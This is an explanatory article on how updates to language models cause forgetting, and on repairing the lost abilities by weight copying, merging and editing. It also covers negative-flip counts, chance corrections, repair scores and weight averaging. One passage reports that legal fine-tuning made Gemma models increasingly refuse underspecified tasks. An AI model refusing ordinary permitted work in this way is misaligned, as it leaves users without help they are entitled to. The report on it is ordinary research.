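# Restoring Lost Capabilities in Updated Language Models Without Retraining: Weight Copying, Model Merging and Model Editing

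## What an update can cost a model, and what can be repaired without training

Developers keep training language models after release, and a model that improves at one task this way often gets worse at others. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on questions from US medical licensing exams. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

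Losses of that size are rare. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned 14 models in this way and counted 30 drops of three percentage points or more on tests outside the training task. Nineteen were smaller than ten points, and only the GSM8K collapse exceeded forty. But 13 of the 14 models had at least one such drop.

This is an instance of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new data damages what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many abilities, but training adjusts them only to reduce error on the new examples. If those examples are all medical, that error doesn't measure whether the model is getting worse at arithmetic.

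The usual remedy is to train the model further, with examples of the lost ability mixed in. This requires data that the model's holder may not have, since developers seldom publish their training text. It also takes computing time and can cause further losses. Anyone who has the weights of both the old and the updated model can instead try to calculate a repaired set of weights from the two, which takes less computation.

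### Weights, modules and updates

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. Its weights are the numbers that determine this computation. Qwen3.5-4B has about four billion weights. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, the model represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers and passes these lists through 32 layers, one after another.

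Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list of numbers, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's list separately. Most of the computation in both parts consists of multiplying these lists by matrices of weights. Each matrix is called a linear module. Standard attention has four, the query, key, value and output projections. A feed-forward module that turns 2,560 numbers into 9,216 contains 2,560 × 9,216 weights, or about 23.6 million. Outside the layers, an embedding table supplies the starting list for each of the roughly 248,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

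A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, and an update leads from one checkpoint to another. Fine-tuning continues training on a fairly small collection of examples, often questions paired with good answers. Continued pretraining returns to the model's original task, predicting the next token of ordinary text, but uses a large body of text from one domain. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder from its general model Qwen2.5 this way. A new release can involve either method, several rounds of both, or a different network altogether. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of published models before and after updates. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, affecting less than about a fifth of test items, but it was worse on questions about culture. Commercial training pipelines evidently cause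 some forgetting, though less than many laboratory set-ups.

Call the model before the update the old version and the model after it the updated version. The weight difference is the updated version's weights minus the old version's, matrix by matrix:

Δ = W(updated) − W(old)

If a weight was 0.50 before the update and 0.53 after it, its entry in Δ is 0.03. The merging literature calls Δ a task vector. It contains every change the update made to the weights, but doesn't show which entries caused gains and which caused losses. Much of the work on repair is deciding which parts of Δ to keep.

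### Erased ability and unexpressed ability

A low score after an update can mean that the weights no longer support the ability, or that they still do but the model doesn't show it when tested. To score a point, a model has to interpret the question as intended, produce the right content and write it in a format the scoring program can read. An update can disrupt any of these steps.

A change in answer format is the easiest to observe. Harmon and colleagues asked a model specialised for code "Who was the president of the US?" and found that it might reply and then continue with program code. The code often had answers embedded in it, which made the true answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the model probably still had the facts.

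Weaker instruction following has a similar effect. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results on MathIF, a test that adds a condition to each mathematics problem, such as answering only in lowercase letters. Fine-tuning raised mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered the instruction-following score from 50.1% to 21.3%. The permitted length of an answer can also determine which version looks worse. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave 50 competition problems to two releases of Microsoft's Phi model. With answers cut off after 128 tokens, the older Phi-3-mini solved 30% and the newer Phi-3.5-mini 16%. At 512 tokens, the newer model led by 40% to 36%. The sample is small (the first gap is seven problems), but the reversal suggests that neither test measures mathematical ability alone.

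In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a model can do under good prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. They fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical material. In the Gemma models trained on legal data, knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% relative to the original. Willingness to attempt an underspecified task fell by 54.9%, because the models increasingly refused, and verbosity fell by 39.3%. Default behaviour therefore changed more than competence, though the loss of competence was not negligible.

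When an update changes how a model interprets a task, the change is harder to detect from the model's outputs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, isolated this effect with invented biographies, so they could control exactly which facts a model was trained on. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, then on answering questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 others. Within the first 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Briefly retraining the damaged model on half of the original questions restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%, and the same procedure still gave 96% at the end of the final stage. The retraining did not supply the answers to the other half, so those facts must still have been in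 the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply stored knowledge to that kind of question.

Real erosion happens as well. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts while they tracked old facts that it had answered correctly. When the new facts concerned invented people, recall of the old ones collapsed, recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Their explanation combines two processes:

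- Training on the new facts shifts the internal representations of all facts in one common direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves them distinguishable from one another, so the loss is reversible.
- Small changes specific to each fact accumulate more slowly, and these do lasting damage.

To test the first part, they subtracted a single dominant direction from the weight difference of each matrix, which largely removed the collapse. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. When the new facts concerned real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the same subtraction restored most of it. These results come from one small model and simple facts, and may not carry over to skills such as multi-step reasoning.

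Anyone who holds the old version can in principle recover even an erased ability, because the old weights still contain it, but doing so may mean giving up part of the update. A narrow correction may be enough if one shared shift hides the ability, but if thousands of small changes have degraded it, restoring it will probably mean giving up more of the update's gains. A successful repair also does not prove that the updated version had kept the ability. The medical model's GSM8K score returned to 81.6% after a repair that combined the two checkpoints, so the restored arithmetic could have come from either.

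### Copying, merging and editing

Weight copying replaces chosen weights in the updated version with the corresponding weights from the old one. The copied unit may be a linear module, a whole layer, or something smaller, such as one token's row in the embedding table. Δ becomes zero for the copied weights and stays the same for the rest. The approach assumes that the lost ability depends on a limited number of places in the network, so most of the effort goes into finding them. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, run both versions on the same task inputs and look for the modules whose outputs differ most in average size.

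Model merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes it as working directly on the weights, with no additional training data and little or no optimisation. The simplest form, weight averaging, sets each weight to (1 − α) times its old value plus α times its updated value. This equals the old value plus αΔ, where Δ is the change made by the update, so α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 the updated one. Other methods filter Δ by discarding the entries or directions that look like by-products of training, then add the rest to the old weights. Merging usually acts on the whole network, and many methods can be used without knowing which ability the update damaged.

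Model editing makes a small, calculated change to a few weight matrices so that the model gives a chosen answer about a chosen fact. It draws on a view of feed-forward layers as a memory of keys and values. In the version that Palit and colleagues use, the key is a person's name together with the attribute in question, such as a home town, and the value is the answer. An edit changes the value that one key retrieves and is meant to leave the others unchanged. Editing does not strictly require the old version of the model, since the correct answer can come from any source. It suits losses that someone can write down as a list of facts, which excludes the loss of a skill such as long division.

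### What the repairs require

All three families require access to the weights of the model being repaired. If the model is closed, only the company that holds the weights can apply them, not people who use the model through a web page or a programming interface. Copying and merging also require the old version's weights, so neither can be used if the developer has withdrawn that version without publishing its weights.

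The two versions must also have matching architectures. Yoon and colleagues treat two linear modules as compatible only if they have the same name, which identifies their place in the network, and the same shape. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares successive releases and shows that they do not always meet this condition. In the table, "linear attention" is a variant of attention with different projection matrices and is unrelated to the term "linear module".

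| Update | Layers | Standard / linear attention layers | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 to 36 | 36 / 0 to 36 / 0 | 151,936 to 151,936 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 to 32 | 32 / 0 to 32 / 0 | 32,064 to 200,064 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 to 32 | 36 / 0 to 8 / 24 | 151,936 to 248,320 |

The first update is a refresh of the same network, and every matrix has a counterpart. The second keeps the number of layers but reorganises the attention heads, so only some matrices still have a counterpart of the same shape. In the third, most of the old attention modules have no counterpart.

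Even when two networks have weight matrices of the same shape, they can develop equivalent neurons in a different order if they start from different random weights. Averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated numbers. Crisostomi develops a method for aligning such networks before merging them. An update that starts from the old weights largely avoids this problem because each weight keeps its position, so most methods assume that the two versions share an ancestor. Chen and colleagues caution that a matrix can keep its dimensions from one generation to the next but receive quite different inputs.

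These repairs are usually called "training-free", meaning that nobody trains the repaired model's weights on a set of examples, but they may still need data or computation. Abro and Tahir's method needs only the two checkpoints. Copying by activation requires forward passes, which run the models on task inputs without changing them. Some merging methods need calibration data, a small sample, sometimes with labels, for estimating how important each weight is.

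Many methods also require testing candidate settings, such as values of α or numbers of modules to copy. Yoon and colleagues tried five numbers of modules at each of five answer lengths. This testing can take far more compute than the arithmetic. Crisostomi's thesis presents a way to cut the compute needed for evaluations in an automated search over merges by a factor of up to 50. Some editing methods also run a short optimisation by gradient descent to find the vector that a matrix should output for the edited fact, before they calculate the change to the matrix.

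Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, stretch the term "training-free" furthest. They train a small corrective network for each of nine fine-tuned models, then train a second network to generate such corrections for other models with the same pretrained base. Repairing a newly damaged model then takes 150 unlabelled prompts and one pass through the generator, with no further training. This counts as training-free only if somebody else has already built the generator.

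## Establishing what was lost and how to score a repair

Repairing an updated model requires knowing what it lost, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of several open-weight models. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points between versions 0.2 and 0.3, but version 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved.

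### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old version answers correctly and the updated version answers wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of items

An update's gains and losses on individual questions can largely cancel out in overall accuracy. Sheng and Lu gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but Llama 3.1 missed 277 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly (negative flips) and correctly answered roughly 260 that Llama 3 had missed (positive flips).

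Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states the denominator. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it for image classifiers as negative flips divided by all items. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old version got right. For the Llama update, the rate is 9.2% of all items (277 of 3,000) or 29.1% of the old version's correct answers (277 of 951). The first rate is easier to relate to a change in accuracy. The second measures the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong, which is closer to what a user notices.

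Almost any retraining would cause some negative flips, where the new model gets an item wrong that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of all images without changing overall accuracy. A negative flip on one item is therefore weak evidence that an update erased anything.

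Flips are harder to define for summaries, advice and other open-ended text. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compares each version's output with a reference answer and counts a negative flip when the similarity score falls. Because even a tiny fall counts, it also reports the average size of the fall. For multiple-choice questions, it proposes a stricter count that also includes items where the two versions give different wrong answers, since users may have learned to work around the old mistakes.

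A separate model can also judge which version's answer is better, but the negative flip rate then depends heavily on the judge. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, trained Mistral 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and compared its responses before and after. On one dataset, 55.9% of the responses were negative flips according to a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings), 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% according to Llama 3 70B.

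### Correcting for lucky guesses

If the old version of a model guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the updated version guesses a wrong one, that counts as a negative flip even though the model has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many such flips to expect and subtract them.

They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is then, on average, one lucky guess. A model with accuracy a gets a share 1 − a of the items wrong, so its share of lucky guesses is (1 − a) / (k − 1). A flip due to chance requires a lucky guess from the old version and a wrong answer from the updated one. If the two are independent, the expected share of such flips is:

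F(chance) = (1 − a(old)) / (k − 1) × (1 − a(updated))

Chance-corrected forgetting is F − F(chance), or zero if that is negative, where F is the share of all items that are negative flips.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. The old version's lucky guesses make up 0.20 / 3, or 6.7% of items. Multiplying this by the updated version's error rate of 0.30 gives 2%, the amount to subtract from F. With no positive flips, F is 10% and corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but give "about 6%", which doesn't follow from their formulas. If the updated version had also gained 5% of the items, F would be 15% and corrected forgetting 13%, even though the two accuracies would be the same.

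The formulas also limit how much a model can forget to the share of answers the old version knew. If the old version scored 80% on four-option questions, it knew an estimated 73.3% of the answers and guessed another 6.7% correctly. Forgetting 8% of all items would then mean losing about 11% of what it knew.

Neither assumption holds exactly. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses correctly half the time, so the correction is too small. An updated version whose weights have barely changed will probably repeat many of the old version's guesses, so the correction is too large. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times with random sampling and calculated a second measure from outcomes that agreed across two runs, which correlated strongly with the chance-corrected measure. The correction does not distinguish an erased fact from one that the model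 still stores but no longer produces when asked.

### How much released models forget

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to their pairs of published models on nearly 100 sub-tests, which they grouped into categories such as logic, culture and science. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of items, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. The table shows some of their results. "7B" means seven billion weights, and a base model has had only pretraining.

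| Update | Model | Forgetting overall | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | Knowledge, 13.7% (14B) |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | Liberal arts, 20.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | Knowledge, 23.4% (14B) |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | Culture, 25.3% |
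| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | Culture, 15.7% |
| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B | 3.9–7.7% | Culture, 12.1% (7B) |
| Reasoning training on much mixed data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | Culture, 7.6% |
| Reasoning training on much mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | Culture, 49.9% |

Many of these updates also brought large gains. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, lost 8.2% of items and gained 11.0% after instruction tuning, so its average accuracy would show only an improvement.

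Among the reasoning models, the range of the training data seems to matter most. Models trained only on code or mathematics forgot more than those trained on a mixture, while supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning showed no systematic difference. Larger models usually forgot less. The models differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons don't isolate causes. The high figures for culture also need some caution, because that category contains only two sub-tests, one on sports and one on movie recommendations.

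It is unclear how much of this forgetting was only a change in answer format, because Harmon and colleagues describe such cases without counting them. Besides the answers buried in program code, they found models that gave a number instead of the requested letter when the answer options were numbers.

In their tests, models that had undergone continued pretraining appeared to forget much more when given a chat-style prompt without worked examples than when given examples, so most of that extra loss was an artefact of the prompt. They also replaced the program that extracts answers by fixed patterns with a language model that read the last part of each response. This reduced the apparent forgetting of one outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but left the overall trends the same. Format therefore seems to explain some of the most extreme results but not the general pattern. Both checks are worth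 running before planning a repair, since improving a prompt takes less work than changing the weights. Averaging the old and updated weights did not reliably reduce forgetting in their tests.

### Predicting which items will regress

If developers could predict negative flips with little computation, they could send risky requests to a human reviewer or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal available while the models run can predict these flips. They used five pairs of successive releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion weights per model, and treated the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. They gave the models two tests each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The models always output the most probable next token, so that repeated runs would give the same answers.

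Some of the signals come from one version alone. The main one is confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Other signals compare the versions:

- Likelihood drift is the difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same written answer.
- Token-level divergence compares their full predictions for the next token at each step of that answer.
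- Representation drift measures how far the last layer's output has moved.

Sheng and Lu used the updated version's confidence as the baseline. For each of the other signals, they fitted a simple statistical model with and without it, then measured the improvement on held-out items. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

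No signal was best on every test. Confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH, where adding likelihood drift or token-level divergence raised the score by 0.055 to 0.086 for three of the five pairs. These two signals also helped most often on programming, but HumanEval, the smaller programming test, had only 10 to 17 negative flips per pair. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

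The old version's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but little better than chance on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64), so negative flips are also not just the questions that were hardest for the old version.

Most of these results concern items that the old version is known to have answered correctly, but in normal use nobody knows which items those are. When Sheng and Lu included all items, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

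They then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of items to the old version. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, ranking GSM8K problems by confidence caught 40% of the negative flips, and token-level divergence caught 27%. From Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, confidence caught none of the flips on HumanEval, while token-level divergence caught 29% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. That was the only clear net gain in the three cases they report, and they chose the signals after seeing the results. Finding out what an update broke still requires running both versions on questions with known answers.

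### Scoring a repair

The most obvious score for a repair is the share of the lost performance that it brings back:

recovery = (repaired score − updated score) / (old score − updated score)

The GSM8K score of Abro and Tahir's medical model fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, then rose to 81.6% after repair. The repair recovered 80.5 of the 91.9 points lost, or 87.6%.

On its own, this score is easy to maximise, because putting back all the old weights gives 100% recovery while discarding the whole update. The negative flip rate has the same weakness, as Yan and colleagues pointed out, because a copy of the old model has no negative flips.

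Abro and Tahir therefore sort the tests outside the training task before they score anything. A test is damaged if the update lowered its score by at least three percentage points, improved if the update raised it by at least three, and unchanged otherwise. Their 14 fine-tuned models and nine tests gave 126 combinations, of which 30 were damaged, 55 improved and 41 unchanged. The large number of improved combinations means that a repair can easily destroy gains that nobody trained for. They calculate four percentages:

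- **% healed** is the recovery formula above, averaged over the damaged tests.
- **% preserved** is (repaired − old) / (updated − old), averaged over the improved tests.
- **Non-damage** is the share of unchanged tests on which the repaired model scores less than three points below the old version.
- **On-task retention** is the repaired model's score on the training task divided by the updated version's score.

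Three scores combine these measures using harmonic means. The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy / (x + y), which is close to zero whenever either number is. "Clean-up" combines % healed with non-damage, "Retention" combines % preserved with on-task retention, and "Combined" is the harmonic mean of Clean-up and Retention.

The invented scores below show how this works with one test of each kind.

| | Old version | Updated version | Full reversion | Partial repair |
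|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (damaged) | 80 | 60 | 80 | 76 |
| Reading (improved) | 50 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Trivia (unchanged) | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Training task | 60 | 75 | 60 | 73 |
| % healed | | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| % preserved | | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Non-damage | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| On-task retention | | 100 | 80 | 97 |
| Combined | | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Full reversion scores 100 on recovery alone and the partial repair scores 80, but full reversion gets zero on the Combined score, the same as doing nothing.

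On-task retention is the weakest of the four measures because it divides whole scores instead of gains. In the table, full reversion scores 80% although it loses everything that training added. In the medical example, where accuracy on the training task rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, returning fully to the old version would still score 84%. A repaired model can therefore score in the nineties despite a real loss. Applying the % preserved formula to the training task would avoid this.

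Small losses also make % healed unstable. A one-point error in the repaired score changes % healed by 33 percentage points if the update lowered the original score by three points, but by only about one if it lowered the score by 92. Abro and Tahir give every damaged test equal weight, although most of the losses were small.

Finally, these scores compare totals, so they don't show whether the repaired model answers the same items correctly as the old version did. It could return to 80% on arithmetic by solving a different set of problems. Counting negative flips, the items the old version got right and the repaired one gets wrong, would reveal this.

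### Test size, answer length and choosing settings

On a 50-item test, each question is worth two percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 50 randomly chosen questions will fall between about 36% and 64% in 95% of cases, so a difference of a few points means very little.

Because both versions answer the same questions, counting flips (questions that only one version gets right) allows a more sensitive comparison than two separate accuracies. The standard method is a paired test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the rest split between the versions more unevenly than chance would explain.

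Yoon and colleagues compared two Phi models. With short answers, the older model solved 15 of 50 problems and the newer one solved 8. If the newer model solved nothing that the older one had missed, there were seven negative flips and no positive ones, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If the two models solved entirely different problems, there were 15 negative and 8 positive flips, and that probability rises to 21%. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers also need the flip counts to judge the loss.

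Larger tests help, but small losses are still hard to establish. A three-point loss on a 500-item test is 15 questions. If that came from 40 negative and 25 positive flips, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 8% of the time. Abro and Tahir set their three-point threshold at about three times the one-point drift they measured in their own evaluations. Their tests have between 500 and 2,000 items, so a few of the milder cases among their 126 combinations may have crossed the threshold by chance. Such errors also make repairs look more effective than they are, because if the updated model scored low on a test by chance, its score will tend to recover partly after any small change to the model.

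The limit on answer length can create or hide flips. When a model reaches the limit before it states its answer, the scoring program marks the item wrong, whatever the model could have done with more room. In the Phi comparison, a longer limit reversed which version looked better. Researchers deal with this in different ways:

- Harmon and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens for most models, which was always enough.
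- Abro and Tahir set no limit.
- Sheng and Lu allowed between 256 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the test, and excluded answers that reached the limit.

Excluding unfinished answers keeps false flips out of the count, but it leaves fewer questions in the test. It can also hide a real loss if the update made the model too wordy to finish within a product's length limit. Reporting how many answers each version failed to finish would show whether this happened.

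Most repairs have settings, such as the averaging weight α or the number of modules to copy. Trying several settings and reporting only the best result exaggerates the benefit. Suppose each of five useless settings changes the outcome on five items of a 50-item test, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. If the settings behave independently, the best of them will appear to gain about five percentage points on average, and this illusory gain grows as more settings are tried.

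Researchers should choose a repair's settings on one group of items and report results on another. Any items used to locate the damaged modules belong in the first group. The second should be a fresh sample of the whole task, including questions that the updated model still gets right. If it contains only known negative flips, the updated model scores zero before the repair, so no change can make it look worse. Random guessing would appear to recover about a quarter of the flips on four-option questions.

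## Averaging the old and updated weights

Weight averaging mixes the old and updated values of every weight in the same proportion:

W(α) = (1 − α) × W(old) + α × W(updated)

If a model has two weights, 2.0 and 3.0 in the old version and 2.2 and 3.2 in the updated one, averaging the versions with α = 0.5 gives 2.1 and 3.1, and α = 0.25 gives 2.05 and 3.05. The averaged model is the same size as either version, so it takes no more compute to run.

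Researchers differ on whether α is the old or the updated version's share of the average. Harmon and colleagues use it for the old version's share, so their α of 0.8 is 0.2 in the formula above. Below, α is always the updated version's share.

### Choosing α

Averaging requires the two versions to have matching tokenizers as well as matching matrices, so that each token has the same number in both. Otherwise a row of the embedding table may represent different words in the two versions, and averaging mixes them. An update that only adds tokens is less of a problem, because the new rows have no old counterpart and can stay as they are. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) handled new tokens this way when they trained Google's Gemma 3 models to recommend products and gave the products their own codes.

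The next step is to build averages at several values of α, typically from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and test each one. Averaging takes little compute. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built nine merges of two 8-billion-weight models in 40 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to test them. Fine-tuning one of the models on about 410,000 instruction examples took 18 hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware.

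Plotting recovery against preservation gives one point for each α. The updated version has 0% recovery and 100% preservation, and the old version has the reverse. The straight line between these two points is a useful baseline because randomly sending some questions to the old version and the rest to the updated one would reach it without merging. If 30% of questions go to the old version, the expected result is 30% recovery and 70% preservation. Averaging is worth doing only if its points lie above this line.

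The final setting should be chosen by a rule set in advance, such as taking the one with the highest recovery among those that preserve at least 90% of the update's gains. The questions used to choose it should be different from those in the final test.

### Why the average of two networks can work

Suppose the two weights above form a network that multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. The old version multiplies the input by 6 and the updated one by 7.04. With averaged weights, the network multiplies it by 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. Averaging the two versions' outputs gives almost the same result, 6.52 times the input. When Δ is small, averaging weights is nearly the same as averaging outputs.

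Now suppose the updated weights were −2.2 and −3.2. This network also multiplies its input by 7.04, so no test could distinguish it from the first updated version. But averaging it with the old version gives weights of −0.1 and −0.1, which multiply the input by 0.01, so the average is useless even though both networks work.

Large networks have the same problem, mainly because unrelated networks order their neurons differently. A layer with d hidden neurons has d! equivalent orderings, but an update that starts from the old weights usually keeps the old order.

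The standard measure of whether two networks can be averaged is the loss barrier. Loss is the error that training reduces. For two networks A and B with about the same loss, the barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between them minus the mean loss at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of L(W(α)) − ½ × (L(A) + L(B))

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is near zero. Crisostomi describes an experiment in which Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of an image model from the same checkpoint, showing each copy the training examples in a different order, and measured the barrier between the results. If the copies separated after an early stage of training, they stayed linearly connected. An update to a finished model starts long after that stage, which is the main reason to expect averaging to work.

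Linear connection also explains how an average can beat the straight-line baseline. Suppose each task's loss is a parabola along the line between the versions, with the old task's lowest point at the old version and the new task's at the updated version. Moving a fraction α of the way from old to updated then causes α² of the damage and brings 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. At the midpoint, recovery and preservation are both 75%, measured in loss. Real losses are not exact parabolas, and accuracy doesn't follow loss exactly, but averaging has an advantage whenever both loss curves bend this way. If there is a barrier between the versions, both losses can rise in the middle, and the average can be worse than either version.

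### From image models to negative flips

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging in 2022 as WiSE-FT. They worked with image models that can recognise categories they were never specifically trained on, an ability that fine-tuning tends to damage. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a model fine-tuned on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. At α = 0.5, the model's score rose from 71.6 to 82.3 on a held-out bird dataset and from 91.1 to 91.5 on the birds it was trained for. With a second fine-tuned model, the held-out score rose from 76.0 to 82.0, again without lowering the score on the trained task.

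Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used averaging to reduce negative flips. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE), questions to a bank (Banking77) and news articles (AG News). The update added more examples of the same classes in one set of experiments and new classes in the other. For example, the voice assistant already handled 47 types of request, and the update added 13 more.

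They compared three ways to update a classifier:

- **Retrained:** fine-tune the original pretrained model again on all the data, old and new.
- **Continued:** train the old classifier further on all the data.
- **Averaged:** average the continued classifier with the old one.

They chose α on a development set, measured the results on a separate test set, and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. Each table cell after the second column gives accuracy, then negative flips as a share of all test items, both in percent.

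| Update | Old accuracy | Retrained | Continued | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, more data | 81.8 | 83.4 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 2.8 | 83.4 / 1.4 |
| Banking77, more data | 82.8 | 86.2 / 3.0 | 86.3 / 1.6 | 85.5 / 0.8 |
| AG News, more data | 85.0 | 88.0 / 3.4 | 88.3 / 2.4 | 88.0 / 1.5 |
| MASSIVE, new classes | 68.8 | 83.9 / 3.2 | 83.8 / 2.4 | 83.2 / 1.4 |
| Banking77, new classes | 80.0 | 86.5 / 2.8 | 86.3 / 1.8 | 86.0 / 1.0 |
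| AG News, new classes | 70.4 | 87.9 / 3.5 | 87.9 / 4.2 | 87.6 / 3.6 |

Averaging roughly halved the negative flips of the continued classifier in most cases. The improvement over the retrained classifier is larger, but part of it comes from starting training at the old weights. On Banking77 with more data, continuing from the old classifier reduced negative flips by 1.4 points, and averaging reduced them by only another 0.8.

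Schumann and colleagues say the averaged classifier maintains accuracy, meaning that its confidence interval overlaps with the retrained classifier's. This standard is lenient when gains are small. On Banking77, retraining with more data raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and the averaged classifier kept 2.7 of them, or 77%. In the other five cases, it kept more than 90% of the gain.

Choosing α is harder when the update adds classes. The old classifier was not trained on them, so its accuracy on them is zero, and the averaged model's falls quickly once the old weights dominate. On AG News, where the update added a fourth topic, no value of α that maintained accuracy gave fewer negative flips than retraining.

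The experiments also show that a shared ancestor doesn't guarantee linear connection. The old and retrained classifiers came from the same pretrained RoBERTa, but a high loss barrier separated them, and they were three times as far apart as the old and continued classifiers. Averaging the old and retrained classifiers gave low accuracy except when the result was very close to the retrained one. A developer who wants to be able to average versions later should therefore train each update from the previous version.

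Schumann and colleagues also averaged the two classifiers' outputs instead of their weights, which takes twice the computation per request. The results were about the same with more data of the same classes, and averaging the outputs was slightly better with new classes. These small differences fit the idea that averaging the weights of nearby networks approximates averaging their outputs.

They tried two refinements. In the first, they trained several updated classifiers with different random seeds, averaged their weights, and then averaged the result with the old classifier. On MASSIVE with more data, this lowered negative flips from 1.4% with one updated classifier to 0.9% with four and 0.7% with sixteen, at almost the same accuracy. Training compute grows with the number of classifiers, and most of the reduction came from the first four.

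The other refinement gives each weight its own coefficient. It estimates how much each old weight matters, F, from the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer, and then sets:

W = ((1 − α) × F × W(old) + α × W(updated)) / ((1 − α) × F + α)

Weights that mattered to the old classifier stay closer to their old values. Negative flips fell from 0.8% to 0.6% on Banking77 with more data but rose from 1.4% to 2.0% on MASSIVE. At the accuracy they required, Schumann and colleagues found no significant overall improvement over a single α, and calculating F takes about as long as one pass through the training data.

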